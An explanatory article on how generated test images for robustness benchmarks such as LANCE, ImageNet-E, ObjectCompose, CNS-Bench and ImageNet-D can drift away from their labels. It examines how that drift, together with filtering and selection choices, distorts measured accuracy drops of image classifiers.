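The researchers tested the method on 15 ImageNet classes that classifiers tend to recognise by their context, such as "dog sled", "hockey puck" and "seat belt". The method produced 781 edited pictures from 750 validation photographs of these classes.

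### The dog sled

One photograph labelled "dog sled" shows huskies pulling a sled. After LANCE turned the huskies into schnauzers, a ResNet-50 no longer recognised the dog sled. In another example, the classifier's confidence in "dog sled" fell considerably even though the new dogs were other popular sled dog breeds.

Unlike in the malamute example, where the breed is the label and the snow is the context, the label here is the sled and the breed is part of the context. The edit is meant to change the breed, and the label stays true as long as the picture still shows a dog sled. The example suggests that the classifier recognises dog sleds partly by their huskies. Prabhu and colleagues think this may be because few schnauzers pull sleds in the training photographs, which seems plausible.

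However, the redrawing may also have changed the sled, for instance by making it smaller or hiding the harness. ImageNet has three schnauzer classes. If the classifier predicted "standard schnauzer", that may have been correct for a dog in the picture and marked wrong only because the label is the sled. Accepting both answers would be fairer.

These are also individual pictures, and the researchers caution that such examples need checking across many images before anyone concludes that a classifier is biased.

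### What the text filter misses

The language model could change the class word itself, for example by replacing "dog" with "cat" in a picture labelled "dog". LANCE therefore discards an edit if the new words are too similar in meaning to the class name. On 500 hand-checked captions, this filter had a false positive rate of 2.8% and a false negative rate of 1.6%.

But some edits remove the labelled object without mentioning it. In a picture labelled "space bar", LANCE changed a typewriter into a stapler, which removed the space bar too. The edit passed because "stapler" has little in common with "space bar", but someone who read the two captions could have predicted that the space bar would disappear.

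Changes that appear in the picture but not in the caption are harder to catch. When LANCE changed "woman" to "middle-aged woman" in the caption of a picture labelled "miniskirt", the generator also changed the woman's clothes. Prabhu and colleagues suspect that it made them more like what middle-aged women usually wear in its training data. The same kind of correlation between class and context could turn one animal into another.

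LANCE would have the same problem if it moved a brown bear onto sea ice. The caption would still contain "brown bear", so the filter would accept the edit whatever colour the generated bear was. LANCE also uses CLIP to check that the picture fits the new caption better than the old one, but a white bear on sea ice would probably pass that check too.

### A 5.8-point drop and 95% label consistency

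ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 79.9% on the original photographs to 74.0% on the edited pictures, a drop of 5.8 points before rounding. Two newer classifiers lost 6.4 and 4.2 points, and CLIP lost 8.0.

As a control, Prabhu and colleagues had the generator reproduce every photograph from its unedited caption. ResNet-50 again scored 79.9%, so passing a photograph through the generator does not by itself lower the score. The control doesn't test whether editing the background also changes the object, because no caption was edited.

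The researchers also asked 15 people whether the original label was still plausible for 50 edited pictures, ten for each kind of edit. On average they said yes for 95% of the pictures, with a reported spread of 4 points. For background edits the figure was 93%, with a spread of 9 points.

A few wrong labels can make up much of a drop this small. Suppose that 5% of the labels are wrong and that ResNet-50 never gives the old label for those pictures. Its accuracy on the correctly labelled pictures is then 74.0 / 0.95, or 77.9%, and the real drop is 2.0 points instead of 5.8. The result changes a lot within the reported spread:

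| Share of wrong labels | Accuracy on the other pictures | Drop from the originals |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74.8% | 5.1 points |
| 5% | 77.9% | 2.0 points |
| 9% | 81.3% | None |

Label drift could therefore explain very little of the drop or all of it. The true effect may be smaller than in the table, because a classifier sometimes still gives the old label after the object has changed. To find out, someone would have to compare ResNet-50's accuracy on only the edited pictures whose labels people accepted with its accuracy on the matching originals. Fifty pictures are too few for this. With only ten background edits, one bad picture can change the result by ten points.

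The 95% is also weak evidence about breeds, because the 15 classes are mostly things like sunglasses and swimming caps, which are much easier to recognise than a husky among malamutes.

Background edits also scored lowest on carrying out the requested change, at 3.3 out of 5. Prabhu and colleagues explain that the generator sometimes altered the wrong part of the picture.

### Hiding the background to check the object

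Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues provide a more direct test in *ObjectCompose* (2024). They used LANCE to change the backgrounds of 1,000 photographs from 500 ImageNet classes. They then hid the background in both the original and edited pictures, so that the classifiers could use only the object. Average accuracy across seven classifiers fell from 84.4% on the originals to 71.6% on the edited pictures, which suggests that LANCE had changed the objects too.

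With the backgrounds visible, the same classifiers fell from 97.7% to 85.4%. This 12.3-point drop is almost equal to the 12.8-point drop without backgrounds. The two aren't strictly comparable, since damage to an object may reduce accuracy more when there is no background. Even so, much of LANCE's effect on these photographs probably came from changes to the objects.

Malik and colleagues were introducing a competing method, so they had a reason to look for this fault. Part of the drop could also have a simpler cause, which is that the redrawing shifted some animals slightly and the outlines made for the originals cut off part of them.

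The test also doesn't measure the rate of label drift, because a malamute with a smeared muzzle is harder to recognise but is still a malamute.

### Keeping the animal and generating the rest

A mask marks which pixels belong to the object. An editor can use one to keep the animal unchanged and let the generator paint only the surroundings.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-E*, did this for 4,352 photographs from 373 animal classes, using masks from an existing dataset. The diffusion model generates a background in steps, and after each step the program puts the original animal back:

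picture = mask × (original animal + noise) + (1 − mask) × generated background

The mask is 1 on the animal and 0 elsewhere. At each step, the program adds as much noise to the animal as the background has, so that the two blend. Almost no noise remains at the end, so the animal is practically unchanged.

ImageNet-E steers the generator towards plain or cluttered backgrounds using a measure of how strongly the picture varies across coarse and fine patterns, rather than prompts such as "in the snow". Other versions use backgrounds from different ImageNet photographs, or backgrounds generated to mislead a classifier. The table shows how many percentage points three models lost. The control adds noise to the photograph and removes it again without steering the background.

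| Background | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.0 | 0.7 | 4.9 |
| Plain | 7.3 | 3.8 | 11.6 |
| Cluttered | 13.4 | 4.9 | 15.3 |
| From other photographs | 13.3 | 6.0 | 20.1 |
| Generated to mislead | 29.9 | 16.5 | 36.1 |

Backgrounds from other photographs caused drops about as large as those from cluttered generated backgrounds, or larger, so the drops are unlikely to be specific to generated scenery. They are also unlikely to come from label drift, because the generator didn't draw the animals.

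A mask also preserves mistakes in the original labels, such as the domestic ferrets labelled "black-footed ferret". But these labels are equally wrong before and after the edit, so the mistakes largely cancel when the tester compares the two scores.

Malik and colleagues allow more varied backgrounds. FastSAM, a segmentation model, outlines the object given its class name, and Stable Diffusion repaints everything else to fit a prompt. The prompt can be the class name, a caption of the original photograph, or a description of a colourful or textured background. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture, so the object's pixels can change slightly. LANCE's control suggests that such small changes hardly affect a classifier.

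### The same photographs with and without a mask

Malik and colleagues also ran LANCE and ImageNet-E on their 1,000 photographs, which allows a fairer comparison than figures from separate papers would. The table shows the average drop, in percentage points, for seven classifiers trained on ImageNet and seven versions of CLIP. For colours and textures, it shows the prompt that caused the largest drop.

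| Edit | ImageNet classifiers | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-E, plain background | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| ImageNet-E, cluttered background | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| ObjectCompose, class name | 3.0 | Rose by 4.2 |
| ObjectCompose, caption of the original | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| ObjectCompose, colours | 14.3 | 18.3 |
| ObjectCompose, textures | 16.2 | 18.6 |
| LANCE, whole picture redrawn | 12.3 | 17.7 |

LANCE's drop lies within the range of the methods that use a mask, so the size of a drop isn't enough to tell whether the generator changed the object. A strange background around an untouched animal can lower accuracy as much as a redrawn animal in a more ordinary scene. In an extreme case, Malik and colleagues generated backgrounds to mislead ResNet-50, and its accuracy fell from 98.5% to 2.0% even though the mask kept the object in place.

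The captions are a rough control because they describe the original scene, so the new background should resemble the old one. Accuracy still fell by 6.6 points. Some of that drop probably comes from the repainting itself, which can leave unnatural edges or lose details that a short caption doesn't mention. Attributing the whole 14.3-point drop for colours to the colours is therefore likely to overstate their effect.

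CLIP did better on images generated with the class name as the prompt than on the original photographs. Malik and colleagues suggest this is because the generator uses CLIP's text encoder. The generator may also have added surroundings typical of the class, or even a second animal of the same kind.

The choice of photographs also matters a great deal. Cluttered backgrounds lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 13.4 points in the original ImageNet-E test but by only 3.1 points here. Malik and colleagues started with photographs that an ensemble of classifiers recognised, then kept those with a clear boundary between object and background and an accurate mask. A new background probably lowers accuracy less on such clear pictures than on most.

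For the same reason, comparison with freely generated pictures can only be loose. The plates that Vendrow and colleagues generated with a learned token lost 15 points in grass, about as much as objects with a mask lost on textured backgrounds. A mask would also have prevented the empty plates, because full plates cut out of photographs would have kept their food.

### What a mask leaves open

Malik and colleagues found that the generator sometimes extended small objects beyond their outlines, so they chose photographs in which the object covers a large area and made the masks slightly bigger. With fine-grained classes, a small extension could change the label. For example, if a mask cuts off the tips of a red fox's ears and the prompt asks for a desert, the generator might extend them into the larger ears of a kit fox.

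A mask that is too large keeps a rim of the old background. A dog in the snow may then still have a thin border of grass around its legs, and this remnant of the familiar scene could help the classifier and make the drop smaller.

The new background may also contain something from another ImageNet class. In one ImageNet-E picture, a ResNet-50 classified a night snake on a complex background as "spider web". Li and colleagues conclude that the background drew the classifier's attention, but if the generated pattern looks like a web, the label is partly right. When they put animals on a leopard pattern, ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 35.5 points. "Leopard" is also an ImageNet class, so some of those errors may have been "leopard" predictions.

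*ObjectCompose* includes an indirect test for unwanted objects. A large CLIP-like model scored 95.8% on the original photographs and 88.3% on the versions with colourful backgrounds. Its accuracy on the latter rose to 93.0% when the researchers added the background to every caption, as in "a photo of a fish in the vivid colorful background". They take this as evidence that extra objects weren't causing the errors. When they looked at the remaining errors, they found that complex patterns were often the cause. This is fairly convincing for coloured backgrounds, where the prompt is unlikely to make the generator draw an animal. The evidence is weaker for prompts that describe a forest or name the class.

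The animal can also be wrong for the lighting or season of the new background, because it keeps the light, shadows and coat it had in the original photograph. A ptarmigan photographed in July will still be brown after an edit places it in deep snow. Its label is correct, but a brown ptarmigan in midwinter is so unusual that a classifier's failure on it may matter little in practice. A generator that redrew the bird could give it the right plumage, but might draw a different bird.

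### Background replacement in 2026

Recent methods find the mask automatically. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, the model Grounding DINO finds the object by its class name and draws a box around it. A second model, SAM, traces the object's outline inside the box, and FLUX.1-Fill then repaints the background. If Grounding DINO picks the wrong object, the pipeline preserves that object and paints over the right one.

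Roder and Schweighofer edit existing pictures instead of generating new scenes. Their program, trained on a few hundred hand-marked pictures, divides a picture into square patches and classifies each as object or background. Large patches give a crude outline, but small ones are harder to classify and require more marked pictures. The program then removes the object, fills the hole, and pastes other objects onto the background. Even filling the hole with scrambled pixels worked well.

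Both teams use the edited pictures to train classifiers. A few ruined animals probably matter less in training data than in a test set, where each wrong label directly affects the score. The FLUX study still lists its sensitivity to the quality of the generated pictures as a limitation.

Roder and Schweighofer also show how strongly a background can affect a classifier when the animals are real. They used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto land or water. When the training pictures showed every waterbird on water and every landbird on land, ordinary training reached only 68.4% accuracy on a test with all four combinations of bird and background. Training with swapped backgrounds raised this to 95.1%. The birds were the same in both cases, so label drift can't explain the 68.4%.

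Some researchers now check the object after an edit. Wang and Lu discard pairs of pictures if removing the background cue has substantially changed anything else or left obvious artefacts. For the published version of *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal (2026) had people rate how well edits by a model called Emu preserved the main object, and the average was 4.86 out of 5. Asking how well the object was preserved is more useful than asking whether the label is still plausible, because it can reveal smaller changes. But the average could be this high even if the animal became something else in a few pictures.

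### Photographs with no generated parts

A tester can avoid the generator by finding photographs of the same class in different places. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) did this to build the CounterAnimal dataset in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They collected 300 to 800 photographs per animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations. They removed unclear and mislabelled pictures by hand, then sorted the rest by background, such as snow, grass or water.

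They then measured how well one version of CLIP recognised each animal on each background. If accuracy varied by more than 5 points, they kept the class and put the photographs from its best background in an "easy" group and those from its worst in a "hard" group. This left 45 classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The table shows that model's accuracy for five of the classes.

| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy (%) | Hard background | Accuracy (%) |
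|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice bear (polar bear) | Snow | 97.6 | Grass | 70.9 |
| Black swan | Water | 93.6 | Earth | 68.9 |
| Flamingo | Water | 79.7 | Sky | 55.5 |
| Vulture | Sky | 87.8 | Tree | 41.8 |
| Dung beetle | Earth | 56.9 | Hand | 17.0 |

Across all 45 classes, this model's accuracy fell from 67.1% to 37.0%. The 30-point gap overstates the usual effect of a background, because Wang and colleagues used the same model to choose the classes and the groups. The other CLIP versions they tested lost between 9 and 24 points.

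Classifiers trained on ImageNet were not used directly in the selection, but they lost accuracy too. ResNet-50 fell from 81.4% to 66.1%, or 15.4 points, and the best of them, ConvNeXt-L, lost 7.7. These figures still come from animals whose backgrounds had already caused trouble for CLIP, so the average effect across all ImageNet animals is probably smaller.

Wrong labels are unlikely to explain most of ResNet-50's 15.4-point drop. Even if all 293 labels that Volkov and colleagues estimated to be wrong were in the hard group, they would make up only about 5% of it and could account for roughly a third of the drop. More labels may be wrong, but the errors are also unlikely to all be in one group.

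However, the two groups show different individual animals, so they differ in more than background. A vulture in the sky usually has its wings spread, while one in a tree is perched and may be half hidden by branches. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) used masks to examine CLIP's errors on CounterAnimal and found that viewpoint, the animal's size in the picture and confusion between similar classes were important causes. Such confounding shifts occur in photographs as well as in generated pictures.

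*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by isolating the animal before classifying it. For two of the CLIP models, the gap between the two groups stayed at around 10 and 6 points with or without this step. Removing the background would have nearly closed the gap if the background caused all of it, so for those models, at least, much of the gap must have other causes.

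CounterAnimal therefore can't isolate the effect of a background as cleanly as a good mask can. But it shows that a change of scene, with the accompanying changes in pose and distance, can lower a standard classifier's accuracy by about 15 points even in photographs that no generator has altered, so a drop of that size on generated images doesn't prove label drift.

Testers could also compare a model's accuracy on these photographs with its accuracy on generated pictures of the same animal against the same backgrounds. One version of CLIP loses 27 points of accuracy on real polar bears when the background changes from snow to grass. If it lost 60 points on generated ones, testers should look at the pictures, because the generator may have turned some of the bears brown.

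## Adding snow by degrees: drift measured at rising strength

*CNS-Bench*, which Olaf Dünkel and colleagues published in 2025, generates the same picture at six strengths, from no snow to heavy snow. Such a series can show how strong the edit had to be before the animal changed, which a single pair of pictures with and without snow can't. The team also had people label a sample of these pictures, so we can count how many no longer show their original class as the edit gets stronger.

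The benchmark covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts. Six shifts are weather conditions, such as snow and fog, and eight are styles, such as cartoon and tattoo. For each class and shift, Stable Diffusion 2.0 generated 50 series of six pictures, or 420,000 pictures in total, using tokens learned from ImageNet's photographs instead of class names. Within each series, the strength of the shift rises from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5. All six pictures start from the same random noise, so they usually share a layout.

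The *CNS-Bench* class list includes several classes from the groups at risk of drift: Siberian husky, red fox, wood rabbit, common newt, ambulance and pickup. It omits most of the classes that are most similar to them, including malamute and Arctic fox. But the classifiers choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so drift towards an omitted class can still lower their scores.

### How an adapter adds snow

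Adding "in heavy snow" to the prompt often changes the whole composition and offers no way to add just slightly more snow. Dünkel and colleagues also tried adding a growing fraction of the difference between the embeddings of the prompts with and without snow, but for some classes the images stopped looking realistic.

They settled on a method from Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*. A generator stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers, called weights. An adapter is a small correction to these tables:

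new weights = original weights + s × (B × A)

B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. To correct a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, B might be 1,000 by 4 and A 4 by 1,000, so the correction takes 8,000 numbers instead of a million. The number s is the strength of the edit. At s = 0 the generator is unchanged, and s can be raised without further training.

Training adjusts only B and A. In the original method, the adapted generator sees only the plain prompt and learns to reproduce this estimate of the noise:

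target = estimate(plain prompt) + η × (estimate(more of the attribute) − estimate(less of it))

Here η is a fixed weight. *CNS-Bench* uses a simpler target that combines the estimates for "husky" and "husky in heavy snow". With either target, the generator learns to add the attribute when the prompt doesn't mention it.

B and A are too small to store many unrelated changes. Gandikota and colleagues found that this helps an adapter change one thing and leave the rest alone. Their adapter for "rusty" made pictures match the word about as well as an older editing method did, but kept them closer to the originals, at a distance of 0.09 instead of 0.25 on a standard scale.

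Training an adapter on a single pair of prompts can still produce unwanted changes. An adapter for age, for example, may also change a person's apparent race. *Concept Sliders* addresses this by training on several versions of the prompts at once, each naming a different race, so that the adapter learns what they have in common.

*CNS-Bench* does the opposite and trains a separate adapter for each class and shift, 1,400 in all. Dünkel and colleagues wanted the adapters to capture how a shift affects each class in the real world, including any confounders. This makes the images more realistic, since snow settles differently on a husky's coat than on a school bus. But if the generator tends to draw a different breed when a prompt mentions heavy snow, the adapter can learn both changes, and a higher strength would exaggerate both. An adapter trained on several sled dogs at once might be safer,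 because the same correction would have to work for all of them, but neither study tested this on breeds.

### Why the adapter starts late

The adapter stays off for the first 25 of the 100 generation steps, so every picture in a series keeps the layout and large shapes of the version without snow. If the adapter were active from the start, it could also change the animal's pose and outline.

The delay should protect large differences between breeds, such as those between a dachshund and a corgi. It gives less protection to coat colour and facial markings, which the generator can still change in the remaining 75 steps.

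Leopard and snow leopard are probably the pair of classes in the benchmark most prone to label drift. The animals have similar bodies, and a paler, greyer coat would make a leopard look much like a snow leopard. The paper gives no results for individual classes, so whether this happens is unknown.

High strengths can also damage the picture. *Text Slider* (2025), which uses adapters of the same kind, warns that very large strengths can make a generator lose some of what it learned in training and distort shapes. An animal can therefore stop matching its original class without matching any other.

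### How many pictures left their class

To compare filters, the team built a labelled set with two of the shifts, heavy snow and cartoon style. They generated 4,000 pictures at each strength, then dropped every series whose picture at strength 0 matched its class caption poorly or was misclassified, so any later losses come from the adapter. This left 2,966 pictures at each strength.

Software approved the easy pictures, which were those that matched their captions well enough according to CLIP and that two classifiers labeled correctly. One classifier was based on DINOv2, a model that learns from pictures without captions, and the other could be any of three standard ImageNet classifiers.

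About 2,700 pictures failed this check. Two people from a group of 14 graduate students labeled each one "class", "partly class" or "not class". One "not class" vote made a picture out-of-class. Otherwise, one "class" vote made it in-class, so the middle category contains only pictures that both people called "partly class".

The table shows the results for the 2,966 pictures at each strength. The last column comes from a separate check of the finished benchmark, in which people judged whether they could clearly see the shift.

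| Strength | Passed by software | Accepted by people | Not counted as in-class | Share lost (%) | Shift clearly visible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,929 | 26 | 11 | 0.4 | – |
| 1.0 | 2,813 | 93 | 60 | 2.0 | 24 |
| 1.5 | 2,479 | 261 | 226 | 7.6 | 49 |
| 2.0 | 2,143 | 355 | 468 | 15.8 | 76 |
| 2.5 | 1,729 | 381 | 856 | 28.9 | 84 |

A weak edit is safe but often of little use, because at strength 1.0 three quarters of the pictures don't clearly show the shift. Going from 1.5 to 2.0 raises the share with a visible shift by 27 points and lowers the share with correct labels by about 8. Going to 2.5 raises the first by only 8 more points and lowers the second by another 13. The comparison is rough because the last column covers all 14 shifts, but it suggests that the highest strength gives a tester little benefit for the added label errors.

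Strength is also an imperfect measure of how much snow a picture contains. Raising it by 0.5 improved the CLIP match between the picture and the shift in only 73% of cases.

### What the 29% includes

The 856 pictures lost at the highest strength include those that both students called "partly class". The students' instructions give the example of a ladybug with the right shape and size but no black dots. Many people would still accept such a picture, so the share that clearly shows something else must be lower than 29%. The paper plots the two groups separately but doesn't give the number of pictures in each.

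The total of 856 losses also covers both snow and cartoon style. Each shift supplied half of the pictures, or 1,483 at each strength. If all the losses came from cartoons, the loss rate would be 58% for cartoons and zero for snow. Snow probably caused fewer than half of the losses, because it lowered the classifiers' accuracy much less. In the paper's graphs for this labelled set, the accuracy scale runs from about 80% to 100% for snow and from about 40% to 100% for cartoons.

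Some of the apparent errors on cartoons may be correct answers. Classifiers tended to fail abruptly on cartoons at around strength 1.5, and Dünkel and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may have answered "comic book", which is an ImageNet class. That answer is arguably correct for a picture that looks like a page from a comic.

### A safe strength depends on the classes

People who edit photographs to make extra training pictures have run into the same limit. They usually measure strength by how much noise they add to the photograph before the generator removes it. *DiffAug* (2023) found that with enough noise, a picture of a dog may no longer show its original class. The method removes the noise in a single step, so the pictures that changed class also tend to look bad, and a classifier can learn to be less confident about them. The generators in these tests remove the noise in many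 steps, which gives better-looking pictures, but a picture of the wrong class can then look as good as the rest.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition*, show how much the usable strength depends on the classes. With 100 ImageNet classes, they could use a strength of 0.9, where 1 replaces the photograph with pure noise. Adding pictures from a generator with no extra training on these classes raised a classifier's accuracy from 65.3% to 76.8%.

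With bird species and aircraft types, the same strength often produced pictures that were distorted or irrelevant, or that looked plausible but showed the wrong species or type. The researchers therefore lowered the strength to 0.1 for generators without extra training, which kept the labels correct but added little that was new. On a set of 810 species of animals, plants and fungi, pictures from two such methods lowered accuracy from 41.9% to 39.0% and 37.8%. Li and colleagues attribute this to details that were wrong for the species, and sometimes to pictures that didn't show the species at all.

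The *CNS-Bench* curve averages over classes as different as broccoli, grand pianos and huskies. If similar classes drift at lower strengths, as the work on birds and aircraft suggests, a strength of 1.5 may be reasonable for a piano and too high for a husky. But adapter strength and amount of noise are different quantities, so these studies don't establish the limit for a husky.

### A filter with four scores

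To keep more of the good pictures that a CLIP caption check would reject, *CNS-Bench* combines four scores:

- CLIP's match with "A picture of a husky"
- CLIP's match with "A picture of a husky in heavy snow"
- CLIP's similarity between the picture and its version at strength 0
- DINOv2's similarity between the same two pictures

The filter removes a picture if at least two of the scores are too low. A good picture of a husky in a blizzard may match the first caption poorly but still match the second and resemble the original. The team set each threshold so that the score alone would catch more than 90% of the out-of-class pictures.

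The new filter caught 88% of the pictures that people had labeled out-of-class and removed 12% of the good ones. CLIP alone caught 90% and removed 36%. The new filter may do slightly worse on other pictures, because the team seems to have chosen its thresholds on the same pictures it used to evaluate them.

CLIP alone judged 65% of all the pictures correctly and kept 64% of the good ones. Even allowing for rounding, these figures can be this close only if less than about 8% of the pictures in the evaluation were out-of-class. Over all six strengths, 9% of the labelled pictures weren't counted as in-class. If the evaluation used the whole labelled set, some of that 9% must have been "partly class" pictures that didn't count as out-of-class.

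### How filtering changes the measured drop

Dünkel and colleagues measured how much a ResNet-50's accuracy dropped on four versions of the labelled set. The drop with their filter was close to the drop on pictures that people had approved. The drop was smaller with CLIP alone and much larger without any filter.

An example with partly invented numbers shows why. Out of 1,000 pictures at the highest strength, 290 are out-of-class. Suppose the classifier recognises 80% of the 710 good ones and never gives the old label to an out-of-class picture. Suppose also that the good pictures a filter removes are harder than average, so the classifier recognises only 60% of them.

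| Pictures used | Good pictures kept | Out-of-class pictures kept | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by people | 710 | 0 | 80% |
| Four-score filter | 625 | 35 | 78% |
| CLIP alone | 454 | 29 | 86% |
| No filter | 710 | 290 | 57% |

Without a filter, the classifier appears much worse than it is. Filtering with CLIP alone makes it appear better than it is, because CLIP discards so many of the hard pictures. CLIP alone lets through fewer out-of-class pictures than the new filter, but they make up a larger share of what it keeps, 6.0% compared with 5.3%.

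The filter also affects which series the benchmark contains, because it keeps a series only if all six of its pictures are valid. Each strength therefore has 32,028 pictures of the same set of animals and objects, which makes the strengths comparable. But only 46% of the original series passed. A husky that is recognisable up to strength 2.0 but not at 2.5 is missing from the results at every strength. The remaining series are probably the ones in which the shift was gentlest, so the published drops may be smaller than a random selection of good pictures would give.

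### What gets past the filter

If 29% of the pictures at the highest strength are out of class and the filter's error rates hold there, about 5% of the pictures it keeps at that strength are out of class. The same calculation gives 2.5% at strength 2.0 and 1.1% at 1.5. Averaged over all six strengths, about 1.5% of the finished benchmark would be out of class, or four or five pictures in 300.

In a direct check, two people looked at each of 300 randomly chosen pictures from the benchmark. *CNS-Bench* reports that 3 of the pictures, or 1%, were out-of-class. With a sample this small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 3%, so the check agrees with the calculation. Only about 50 of the pictures would have come from the highest strength, so the check provides very little information about drift at that level.

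The average of 1% is reassuring for the benchmark as a whole, but a remaining label error rate of 5% at the highest strength would matter a lot for the best classifiers. ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 91% at strength 0 to 72% at 2.5. If 5% of the labels at 2.5 are wrong and ResNet-50 is always marked wrong on those images, its accuracy on the rest is 76%, so most of the drop is real. A large version of DINOv2 falls only from 92% to 86%, and the same correction raises its accuracy at 2.5 to about 91%, which leaves almost no drop. Differences between very robust classifiers are therefore hard to measure at this strength.

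The choice of models for the filter may also affect the results. The team avoided models trained on ImageNet so that the filter wouldn't favour the classifiers being tested, but the benchmark also tests CLIP and DINOv2, the two models in the filter. The ten classifiers with the smallest drops relative to AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier used as the baseline, are all versions of these two. They were trained on far more pictures than most of the others, which may fully explain their smaller drops. It's also possible that the filter kept pictures that are easy for CLIP and DINOv2 to classify. Comparing all the classifiers on pictures chosen only by people would separate the two explanations.

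A comparison with real photographs gives no evidence that drift has made the benchmark too hard, at least for broad categories. Dünkel and colleagues made a version of the benchmark with ten object categories, all broader than a breed, from OOD-CV, a set of photographs with labelled changes such as weather. A ResNet-50 trained on OOD-CV's training photographs scored around 95% on the generated pictures up to strength 1.5. Its accuracy fell at higher strengths but stayed above its accuracy on the real photographs, which was 70% for the 273 with snow. The team thinks the photographs are harder partly because they also differ in quality and object size.

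### Would the method notice a change of breed?

The annotators could probably catch a saxophone that had lost its shape, but a husky that had become a malamute is much harder to notice. They saw the class name and one example photograph from ImageNet, and were advised to search for more pictures if they didn't know the class. The instructions define "not class" as a picture that clearly doesn't show the class, and give a failed saxophone and a failed hammerhead shark as examples. An annotator who doesn't know sled dogs would have little reason to reject a malamute in a husky image.

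The software that passed the easy pictures may have been better at telling breeds apart. Both of its classifiers had been trained on the ImageNet breeds, so a malamute labelled "husky" would have passed only if both misclassified it. Snow might cause this by shifting a classifier's scores towards the husky, much as the pasted person shifted them towards the malamute in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*. But most pictures in which the dog had changed breed would probably have failed the check and gone to the students.

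If so, most of the unnoticed changes are among the pictures that the software rejected and people accepted. At the highest strength there are 381 of these, or 13%. Many are surely good pictures that were hard for the classifiers, since finding such pictures was the reason for asking people. But someone who knows the breeds could count and check the dogs among them with little effort, to look for drift that can't be seen in the published figures.

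The filter has a similar weakness. Like CLIP alone, its two caption scores can miss a change of breed, and so can its two similarity scores if the dog's position and the background stay the same. A husky almost buried in snow is still a husky, but its picture may look so different from the original that both similarity scores are too low to pass. For close breeds, the filter could therefore remove valid pictures and keep drifted ones. The overall figures of 88% and 12% can't rule this out, because only a few of the 100 classes have a close lookalike that pictures would drift towards when snow is added.

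Including close classes doesn't seem to change the average drop much. The team repeated the snow and cartoon tests with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which include all of the dog breeds. The ResNet-50 started from a lower accuracy, but its average drop was similar to the drop on the original 100 classes. If drift between breeds were very common, the drop should have been larger. The evidence is weak, though, because the average includes hundreds of objects with no close neighbour, and a filter or classifier that can't tell two breeds apart would hide a change from one to the other.

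Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves some confounders, which they trace to biases in CLIP's training data. They write that a failure therefore can't always be attributed to the intended shift alone. If CLIP associates huskies with snow, that association could affect both how the generator draws the dog, through its text encoder, and how the image is checked.

The series make it much easier to check whether a picture still matches its label. A reviewer with six pictures of the same dog can compare the muzzle, eyes and markings at strength 0 with those at each higher strength and note where they first change, instead of deciding from a single picture whether it is a husky or a malamute. *CNS-Bench* already records a "failure point" for each classifier, the lowest strength at which it gets a picture wrong. If the classifier fails at 1.5 and the dog doesn't change until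 2.5, the classifier was wrong at 1.5, but if the dog changes first, the classifier may have been right.

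## Keeping only the pictures that classifiers get wrong

*CNS-Bench* removes pictures that may no longer show their class. Other test builders remove the pictures that classifiers get right, because a test that every model passes can't show where models fail. If a picture's label is false, a classifier that recognizes the picture correctly is marked wrong, so the picture tends to stay in the test.

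### An easy pool and a hard test

ImageNet-D covers the 113 classes that ImageNet shares with ObjectNet, largely household objects such as backpacks, benches and ladles. Besides the 468 backgrounds, Zhang and colleagues tried each class with 47 textures and 32 materials, as in "A knitted backpack" and "A backpack made of leather".

Most of the pictures were easy to classify. One version of CLIP recognised 95.8% of the objects on new backgrounds and about 94% of those with new textures or materials, compared with 74.6% of ImageNet's photographs. The team therefore kept only pictures that three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50 all misclassified. After people checked these, 4,835 remained, 3,764 of them with changed backgrounds.

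The table shows accuracy, in percent, for models not used in the selection. The last column comes from a control in which the team applied the same selection to ImageNet's photographs.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-D | ImageNet photographs that the four models got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 67.7 | 12.6 | – |
| ViT-L/16 | 68.7 | 9.3 | – |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0 | 21.9 | 11.1 |
| LLaVa | 79.3 | 49.7 | 41.4 |
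| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8 | 72.0 | 65.2 |

LLaVa and MiniGPT-4 give written answers to questions about pictures. The team had them choose between the prompt label and the wrong class that CLIP rated highest. Guessing would score 50%, and LLaVa scored about that on ImageNet-D.

Ordinary photographs selected in this way gave even lower accuracy than the generated pictures. For CLIP at least, most of the drop must come from the selection, since a larger version recognised nearly all of the pool. The 46-point drop therefore mainly measures how often models fail on the same pictures, not how much a wheat field interferes with recognising a backpack. Models will also "fail" together if the label is wrong.

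### Why wrong labels survive

As a hypothetical example, suppose a tester generates 10,000 pictures and 300 of them (3%) have drifted. Good classifiers name what these pictures actually show, which doesn't match the labels, so nearly all 300 count as errors. Suppose also that 485 of the other 9,700 pictures (5%) have correct labels but every classifier gets them wrong. The tester keeps about 785 pictures, and about 38% of them have a false label.

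In general:

drifted share of the kept pictures = d × a / (d × a + (1 − d) × e)

Here d is the share of the pool that has drifted, a is the share of drifted pictures that all the classifiers "misread", and e is the rate of genuine errors that they all share. Better classifiers, or more of them, lower e much more than they lower a. With 3% drift and a close to 1, the result is:

| Genuine errors shared by all classifiers | Drifted share of the kept pictures |
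|---|---|
| 10% | 24% |
| 5% | 38% |
| 2% | 61% |
| 1% | 76% |

The selection therefore gets worse at finding hard pictures as the classifiers get better. *Hard or Mislabeled?* found this pattern in ImageNet's photographs. Wrong labels accounted for 18% of the apparent mistakes made by AlexNet, an old and weak classifier, and 42% of those made by the most accurate supervised model in the study.

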